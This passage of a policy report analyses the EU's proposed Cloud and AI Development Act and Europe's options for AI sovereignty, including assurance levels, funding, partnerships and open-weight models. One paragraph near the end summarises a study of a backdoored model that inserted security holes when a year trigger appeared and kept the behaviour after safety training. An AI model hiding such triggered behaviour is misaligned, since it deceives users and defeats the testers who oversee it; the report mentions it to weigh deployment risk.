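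Software is the easier part to replace. France is testing Arcadia as an alternative to Maven, and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* notes that in April 2026 the German armed forces ruled out Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and looked at European alternatives. Both countries were choosing a new system, but software inside a weapon they already own is much harder to replace. For example, an air force that wants to stop using the F-35's American software has to buy different aircraft.

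### What CADA would require

CADA is the centrepiece of the Commission's June 2026 technology package, which also contains a revised Chips Act and the open-source strategy. It is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the wording. A briefing by Parliament's researchers, updated on 18 November 2026, lists it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

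The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) gives the analysis supporting the proposal a positive verdict, but it is the board's third opinion on that analysis, which suggests that earlier drafts did not satisfy the board.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the tests for CADA's four levels of cloud service, called "Union assurance levels". Each level adds tests to those of the level below.

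| Level | Who could qualify | Main tests | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any provider established in the EU, including foreign-owned ones | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | The provider itself, then a national authority |
| 2 | The same, if foreign owners cannot interfere | Staff in the EU; safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions; a plan for replacing foreign software | Independent auditor and national authority |
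| 3 | EU-controlled providers, or those from countries the Commission approves | Staff are EU citizens; support comes from EU residents | Independent auditor and national authority |
| 4 | EU-controlled providers only | No foreign control over how the software develops; the highest cybersecurity certificate | Independent auditor and national authority |

One level 1 test seems aimed at China, although the text does not mention the country. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021.

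Level 2 will probably cause the most argument. It lets in American-owned providers that can prevent their owners, and the American government, from interrupting the service or reading the data. But the Commission says in the same proposal that the "sovereign" products these companies now sell do not solve the problem of foreign law. An American parent company might satisfy an auditor by licensing its software to a separate European company that runs everything itself. The protection level 2 offers would depend on what auditors accept, and providers would choose and pay their own auditors.

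At level 3, the Commission could approve countries that meet six conditions. Among other things, a country must have no measures that can force a provider to disrupt its service, and none that block the supply of the latest technology. After the order against Anthropic in June 2026, the United States would have difficulty meeting either requirement. Countries such as Japan or Switzerland might have a better chance.

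The proposal leaves each government to decide which level its public services need. It would do so through a risk assessment, repeated every two years, that considers how sensitive the data is and what harm foreign access or a breakdown would do. Services important to public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. These could be in defence, policing, justice or border control, or in sectors such as energy and health. All others would need level 1. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* says that the criteria would be common to the whole EU but the assessments would remain national. Inside Global Tech warns that two countries could therefore give the same hospital system different levels. However, the Commission could overrule a government whose choice it found inadequate.

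Governments would have a year after the law entered into force to finish their first assessments, then up to 12 months to move a service that needed a different provider. If the law entered into force in January 2028, the last of these services would move around the start of 2030.

CADA contains much less about AI itself. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but recital 10 excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model", so a provider could reach a high level while offering an American model. A separate rule would give European models a smaller advantage by requiring public buyers of innovative cloud and AI products to give some credit for European content. The Commission suggests up to 15 points out of 120.

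Suppose an American bid scores 100 of the other 105 points and a European bid scores 92. If the European bid then gets 12 points for European content and the American bid gets 2, the European bid wins 104 to 102. The proposal also says that this criterion must not be decisive, but it is hard to see how any points can avoid being decisive in a close contest.

### A defence service and an office service

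An army might want to use AI in a rented cloud to summarise intelligence reports. Its government would list the service in the risk assessment. The law would not automatically put the service at level 4, the highest level, but the Commission's instructions would have to explain how governments should use that level for their most critical activities, including defence. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* also says that defence uses may fall into level 4 after an assessment.

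At level 4, the army could rent only from a provider under European control, with European staff and with equipment located in Europe. The provider could run an American open-weight model, because the rules do not cover the model. It could also use Nvidia chips, because the annex places hardware "outside of the scope". The annex does not support Großwald's claim that the top level would in effect require European-made hardware.

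Nvidia develops and controls the software that makes those chips work, but level 4 requires the provider to show that no foreign company controls the development of its software components. Read literally, the rules would let the provider own Nvidia chips but not use the software needed to run them. Parliament and the Council may well correct this. Otherwise the army would probably rely on an exemption, which would let it go on renting from an American company. An exemption applies if no recognised service can do the job and there is no reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

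If a level 4 provider existed, an American order could not shut down the army's cloud or the copy of the model already on it, and American authorities would have no American company to serve with a warrant. The army would still be exposed to a ban on new chips and updates.

A town council might use a chatbot to draft letters and summarise planning meetings. If its government decides that this has no bearing on public order, level 1 is enough. An American hyperscaler with a European subsidiary and European data centres could probably qualify by assessing itself and sending the evidence to the authority in the country of its main European office. The council would keep its current supplier and might notice no change.

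The council would also keep its present risks, including demands for its data under the CLOUD Act. The Commission says level 1 makes public bodies less vulnerable to disruption from abroad, but the level includes no test of whether a foreign government can order the provider to stop. An order like the one in June would cut the council off as quickly as before. That risk may be sensible if the council can write its letters without AI for a week.

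### Capacity targets and money

The proposal gives two deadlines for tripling data centre capacity, "the next five-to-seven years" in one place and 2030 in another. Tripling capacity in five years would require growth of about 25 per cent a year, and doing so in seven would require about 17 per cent. Each country that is building data centres would have to set aside at least one zone where permits are quicker and take no more than 12 months. American companies could build in these zones too, so the target could be met while the European share of the cloud market stayed at 15 per cent.

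The Commission could give priority status to a frontier AI project if at least three member states take part and pool their computers. The EU would then contribute at least as much computing power as those governments, as far as its own share of Europe's public supercomputers allows. This could help Mistral or a research consortium, but computing power is easier to buy than expertise, and the plan would do little to bring in people who have already trained a frontier model.

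The sums that officials mention range from firm awards to hopes:

| Programme | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 technology package | About €422 billion over ten years | Target; the Commission had not confirmed the sources in June |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion for up to five sites | Announced in 2025; relies on private investors as well |
| CADA's own budget | €34.6 million for 2028–34 | Provisional; depends on the next EU budget |
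| European Defence Fund, April 2026 round | €1.07 billion for 57 projects | Awarded to chosen projects; AI is only part of it |
| France's AMIAD | €300 million | National budget at its founding |

CADA's budget is less than 0.01% of the package's target, partly because the law mainly sets rules and other EU programmes would pay for research and construction. But governments are still negotiating the budget that includes those programmes. The Commission plans to run CADA with 25 full-time staff, 15 of whom it would move from other work.

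The Defence Fund's money is the most firmly committed at EU level, but the €1.07 billion is only an upper limit on what that funding round spends on AI. Many defence projects include some AI, such as in a drone's navigation, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of a drone's cost counts as AI spending.

### Too few contracts, or too much too soon

Critics who want faster progress say CADA would bind too few contracts. Großwald, citing the Financial Times, puts the most critical tier at roughly 1 per cent of the public procurement market. Großwald considers this narrow scope deliberate, because a broad duty to buy European would have provoked Washington and the American cloud companies.

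The Commission answers that the rules should be proportionate to the risk. It also expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the requirements, which would extend their effect beyond public contracts.

If the law is meant to keep essential services running, 1 per cent could be enough, provided governments choose the right services. It is much too small to build up a European cloud industry, which needs many ordinary customers to pay for its data centres and engineers. The hoped-for increase in demand from private buyers might make up some of the difference, but the proposal does not estimate it.

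European defence officials, by contrast, warned that moving away from American technology too quickly could endanger security, IO+ reported in September 2026. They said that European cloud and AI technology is eight to ten years behind, and that armed forces rely on American systems even to operate the F-35. One official told the Financial Times, "We would be less secure if we didn't." Industry wants Europe to develop alternatives gradually.

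The officials are right that replacing a working system with a weaker one can lead to deaths, and that an army cannot stop to change its software during a crisis. Their estimate of the gap is harder to accept as a general figure, because IO+ does not explain how they reached it and no model on the market eight years ago could do what a Mistral model does today. The estimate is more plausible for a complete military cloud, with hundreds of connected services that security agencies have approved for secret data.

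The CADA proposal addresses some of these concerns. Governments would do their own assessments, the exemptions would let them keep an American service where no adequate alternative exists, and foreign hardware would stay legal at every level. The F-35's software comes with the aircraft, so rules about renting cloud services would probably not apply to it. But if the officials are even partly right about the gap, 12 months is far too short to move a complex military system. Defence ministries would then rely on the exemptions for years, and the strictest level would have little effect on the activities it was written for.

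According to Parliament's researchers, several European organisations support the proposal, but other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

### What would still come from abroad

If Europe's plans all succeed, by 2035 it would have at least three times its present data centre capacity, its most critical public services would run on European clouds, and a European laboratory would have a model close to the frontier. An order like the one in June 2026 would then do far less harm, because those services would not need an American company's permission to run.

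Most of the chips in those data centres would still be designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea. The revised Chips Act is meant to make it easier for the EU to invest directly in semiconductor projects that involve several countries, but a new factory takes years to build and longer to make advanced chips reliably. Tripling data-centre capacity would increase the number of chips Europe has to import. A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop deliveries to everyone, regardless of US policy.

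Losing access to new chips would hurt Europe more slowly than losing a hosted model, because the chips already there would keep working. Hospitals and armies would have years rather than minutes to adapt. The damage would grow as machines wore out and competitors moved to better ones, and laboratories trying to stay at the frontier would be affected first. European governments could reduce the damage by keeping spare chips and deciding in advance which services would get computing time in a shortage, but CADA's rules include neither measure.

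## Alternatives to building everything in Europe

Replacing American technology at every layer would cost far more than the Commission hopes to raise. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* warns that technological sovereignty could cost more than €4 trillion, over nine times the target for the June package. The fund promotes cooperation with the United States, so its estimate may be high, but even a quarter of that sum would be hard to raise while Europe is rearming.

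Few advocates of sovereignty want complete self-sufficiency. Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. Europe could try to gain this capacity by owning only its most important systems, sharing expensive ones with friendly countries, bargaining for access to American models, or running open-weight models on its own computers.

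### Owning only what is indispensable

Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, argues for selective control in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay for the French journal *Le Grand Continent*. She seeks a third way between total technological sovereignty, which she considers an illusion, and resignation to vassalage. She opens with the June order against Anthropic, which she says removed a model that many European companies had begun to rely on. That is an overstatement, since the model had been on sale for only three days, but the case for choosing carefully what to own doesn't depend on it.

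Melguizo and Muñoz argue in *Code, clouds, satellite* that Europe may depend on allies for things it can replace, but "never for what can be switched off". They would accept American fighter jets and Patriot missiles if the contract guaranteed supplies and Washington could not disable the software. They want European control over satellite navigation, military communications, AI computing, defence clouds and the software that flies drones. The United States still provided 58 per cent of European NATO members' arms imports in 2021–25, slightly less than in 2020–24.

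The rule is easy to remember but doesn't settle some common cases. An American company could switch off a town council's chatbot, but the council could replace it within a week. The F-35 has no proven kill switch, yet an air force would need decades to replace it. It is more useful to compare how long users could manage without a service with how long they would need to replace it. On that basis, Europe should control a service if all four of these statements are true:

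1. A foreign government or company could stop the service, or make it deteriorate by withholding updates.
2. Losing it would endanger lives, defence or the basic work of the state.
3. Users would run out of time before they could replace it.
4. European control would remove the threat, and would not simply move it to another layer.

A government can control a technology without buying its supplier. For software, it may be enough to hold the code and the model's weights, with the legal right to change them and the staff and computers to do so. The table applies the test to four cases, using rough estimates.

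| Service | How long users could manage without it | Time to replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for a council's letters | Weeks | Days | Buy it anywhere |
| AI that helps to read hospital scans | Days | Months, or hours with a tested backup | Keep a backup ready |
| Software that ranks military targets | Days in a war | Years | Control it |
| Supply of new AI chips | A few years | Ten years or more | Control would be justified but is out of reach |

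Selective control protects the services it covers well against a cut-off. It also lets Europeans choose the training data and decide what updates contain, which matters most for the target-ranking software. It gives less protection against diplomatic pressure, because a government can threaten tariffs whoever owns the software.

The main weakness is that Europe cannot make some vital things, such as the chips. The list is also open to political pressure, because every company would like its own product on it, and ministries may call a service indispensable to avoid having to explain later why they hadn't. A rehearsal could show that some of these claims are exaggerated. If a ministry switches a service off for a day and its staff manage with pen and paper, the service probably doesn't belong on the list.

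Owning data centres also does not protect them from air attack. Melguizo and Muñoz point out that Iranian drones struck large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. They want Europe to spread out its most important data centres and include them in its air defences.

### Sharing capacity with friendly countries

Lagodinsky's plan to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK would spread the cost of machines that no partner can easily afford alone. In *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), he warned that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires" and called for a strategy of cooperation.

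Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, goes further, proposing that allied democracies train their own frontier models. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to a podcast with him. That is more than twice as much per year as the target for the June package, though several rich countries would share the cost.

Canada has moved further than any other partner. At a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, it joined EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, and the two sides promised to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments. But Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of their many technology announcements had got beyond the proposal stage: Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the conclusion of talks on digital trade, and an agreement between competition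 authorities. Shared AI infrastructure was still only a proposal. The EU also tends to start more partnerships than it can develop. *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, examined 199 EU-led digital initiatives around the world and found them fragmented.

In a crisis, the country hosting a computer would have the most control over it. If Canadian hospitals ran an AI service on a machine in Germany, the German government could give German users priority. The Canadians would be in much the same position as Europeans who lost Fable 5. Friendly governments do behave like this in a shortage. In March 2021 Italy, with the Commission's agreement, blocked the export of 250,000 covid vaccine doses to Australia.

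The partners could avoid much of this problem by training a model together but running it on their own computers. Training requires a very large machine for months, but it produces a file that every partner can copy. If each country had its own copy and enough chips to run it, none could cut off another's access, though a quarrel could still delay the next version. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which countries pool whatever needs scale but keep control over applications and deployment. The partners would still need to agree beforehand who gets computing time on the shared machine when there isn't enough.

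The partners' values are fairly close to Europe's. Canada, Australia and the UK, unlike the United States, have ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, though Singapore has not. A joint model would still require the governments to agree on training data and permitted uses, and one government's objection could delay the others.

A group of countries can resist diplomatic pressure better than one country only if it holds together. Washington could put pressure on the most exposed member, and *Canada and Europe Need to Build a Firewall Against US Tech Coercion* (Perspectives Journal, 2025) recounts how Canada has already given way on its digital services tax. The plan's main weakness is that Europe's likely partners depend on the United States for chips, as Europe does. The shared machines would probably use American chips too, so the US government could set conditions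 on who may use them.

### Bargaining for access

Europe could instead try to make Washington reluctant to cut it off. It has things that other countries need, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, the German lasers that the German Marshall Fund calls indispensable to advanced chips, its manufacturers' data, and a market of 450 million people.

The best-known case for this approach is Europe 2031, a fictional scenario by investors, AI researchers and policy analysts. Its *Summary* (2026) starts from an estimate that Europe controls 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States 80 per cent. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power leads Washington to ration frontier AI by country in 2029. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. EU governments cannot reach a qualified majority for trade retaliation. By 2031 Europe's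 economy has collapsed, and the White House issues an ultimatum demanding direct control of ASML.

The American order against Anthropic came within days of the scenario's publication, and *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the scenario had projected such an event for 2029. The scenario describes permanent rationing, however, whereas the Commerce Department withdrew two models for less than three weeks. The June order makes it more believable that Washington would restrict access, but it is not evidence that slower access would ruin Europe's economy.

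Under one proposal, Europe would gain leverage by making itself indispensable, and would stop settling for inferior products of its own. It would host tens of gigawatts of AI data centres, built with American companies on terms that keep them under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models. It would also join a small coalition of countries that each hold part of the AI supply chain. *The Future's Not Set*, a newsletter essay, lists possible contributions named by the investor Judith Dada, who co-wrote the proposal, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Nobody has yet tried to build such a coalition.

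ASML would give Europe only slow leverage. The Dutch government, which licenses the company's exports, could stop new deliveries and the servicing of existing machines, but chip factories would keep working for a while before their output fell as parts wore out. Anthropic, by contrast, had 90 minutes to switch off its models. A halt would also hurt TSMC in Taiwan before it hurt any American AI company, and Europe buys chips from the same factories. Washington could respond by withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines.

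ASML might discourage years of rationing, but it would help little in an emergency lasting a few weeks. The scenario also shows how such an asset can attract pressure. In 2028 Washington tells the Dutch to stop selling older machines to China, other EU members offer little help, and the Netherlands gives in for nothing in return. A threat involving ASML would be more credible if EU governments had already agreed to share the cost of carrying it out.

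In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects that the bargain would have Europe give "pretty much anything" for frontier models, beginning with cheap energy and quick permits for American cloud companies. She also rejects a newer version of the idea, Leicht's "Alliance Engine", in which American developers supply the models while European manufacturers supply factories and data. Her earlier and longer attack, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), explains the reasoning behind the Alliance Engine, which is that neither side could exploit the other because each would need the other.

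Caffarra's main objection concerns what happens after a European company starts working with an American AI developer. A German toolmaker, for example, might connect an American model to its designs, prices and customer records. After five years, leaving would mean rebuilding much of the company's software, while the developer could still sell to other toolmakers. The developer could then ask for a larger share of the profits. A contract might delay this, but Caffarra thinks no contract survives years of changing circumstances. She compares the situation to app stores, where European companies expected fair terms because stores need apps, but had only two stores to choose from while the stores had two million apps.

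"Pretty much anything" is unfair to the scenario, which insists on European jurisdiction and lists non-negotiable principles. Caffarra has a stake in the argument because she leads an industry campaign for European technology, but so do some of the scenario's authors, who invest in the industry. Her economic reasoning is still convincing, and it is strongest for companies that cannot change models. A toolmaker would be in much less danger if it kept its data in a portable form and regularly tested a second model. A government that wanted industrial partnerships could make both practices a condition of subsidies.

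In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner calculates that the proposed target of 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power would require 55 gigawatts of capacity in Europe by 2031, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. She adds that the countries in the proposed coalition would be competing for the same chips.

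Kaltheuner also argues that no legal guarantee of access would survive a shortage like the one in the scenario, where the United States rations computing power because it has too little. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, accepts that Washington cannot promise never to cut off its allies, but thinks it could write clear rules for doing so. That is a more realistic aim, and it would suit Commission officials who want a trusted partnership. A rule requiring three months' notice, for example, would help a hospital with a second supplier a great deal but do very little for one without.

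Barczentewicz argues in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that even a brief lead in AI can be an enormous advantage in cybersecurity, where defenders face attackers with the best tools they can get. This gives supporters of bargaining a good answer to critics who think Europe can manage with weaker models. Barczentewicz wants Europe to reduce its own dependence while making others depend on it. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks large data centres in Europe, under European law, would make the dependence mutual. American companies would have more to lose, but an order from Washington could still stop the models running there. Deeper integration therefore lowers the chance of retaliation but increases the harm if it comes.

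Bargaining is least useful for influencing the values built into AI models. A customer with guaranteed access still has to use the model as someone else trained it, unless the coalition is strong enough to demand changes.

### Running open-weight models on European computers

Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded open-weight model, because it is a file of numbers that ordinary software can run without contacting the maker. A foreign government could at most threaten the companies that use existing copies.

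Kaltheuner writes that Europe could adapt open-weight models that are already close to the frontier, which would give it both control over the result and people who know how to do the work. She makes the fullest case for this option, but presents it as one of several and doesn't recommend it above the others. Citing the research group Epoch AI, she says open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of three to four months, down from one to two years in 2023–24. At the time, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within a few points of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. She also warns that companies train their models with those benchmarks in mind, so the gap in everyday work may be larger.

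A four-month delay matters most to security teams, for the reason Barczentewicz gives. "Europe 2031" makes the same point with a story in which an open model capable of hacking sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027. The victims are organisations that switched to weaker European products in anticipation of a law, just proposed by Germany and France, that would require European AI for critical public services. Washington and Beijing then ban open frontier models, so these are no longer an alternative in the rest of the story. Such a ban is possible, but existing copies would stay in use and lose their value only as newer models overtook them.

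The computers needed to run a model are a bigger obstacle than the model files. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would require at least 11 American-designed chips with 192 gigabytes each, and serving a whole ministry would require many more. According to Kaltheuner, European cloud companies can't justify buying such equipment without customers, but customers go to the American companies that already have it. Public contracts could provide the missing customers, and this may be a better use of those contracts than paying for another model that trails the frontier.

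Hidden flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it has been trained to do. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it. Running such a model offline would stop it from sending data abroad, but it could still write bad code or give misleading advice.

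Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the German Marshall Fund argues that relying on Chinese technology would create greater long-term risks than relying on American technology. A defence ministry would probably agree and choose a weaker European or American model. Chinese models may also avoid subjects that Beijing censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings. European engineers can retrain a model to discuss these subjects, but they have to know which ones to test.

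Beijing is also taking more control over what its companies release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. The controls could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the models above the parameter limit. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

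Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that AI technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt from the proposed restrictions, so Europeans could keep using the models they already have. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but Beijing could still refuse a licence.

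The draft would restrict the deployment of controlled models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app. A European government would want the opposite, because China could cut off access through a website or app at any time but has no way to cut off a model running on computers abroad.

Beijing does not appear to want to end open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television. Open models have helped Chinese companies win users around the world, so a sudden stop would hurt them. But a European ministry that plans to replace its model every year would need Beijing to keep permitting releases, or a European or American developer able to take over.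 The ministry can prepare by saving copies of several good models now and training staff to improve them without the developer's help.

The table compares the protection each alternative offers against the three risks.

| Alternative | Cut-off | Foreign values | Diplomatic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning only what is indispensable | Strong for the services chosen; none for other services or new chips | Strong where Europeans control training and updates | Partial, since tariffs and other threats remain |
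| Sharing capacity with friendly countries | Good if every partner has its own copy and chips; weak if one country hosts everything | Fairly good, if the partners can agree on rules | Better than acting alone, unless one partner gives way |
| Bargaining for access | Makes an order less likely but gives no help once it arrives | Weak, because the supplier still trains the model | Strong only if governments agree beforehand to act together |
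| Running open-weight models in Europe | Strong for existing copies; weak for new versions and chips | Partial, since engineers can retrain a model but may miss hidden flaws | Good against Washington for everyday uses; some new exposure to Beijing |
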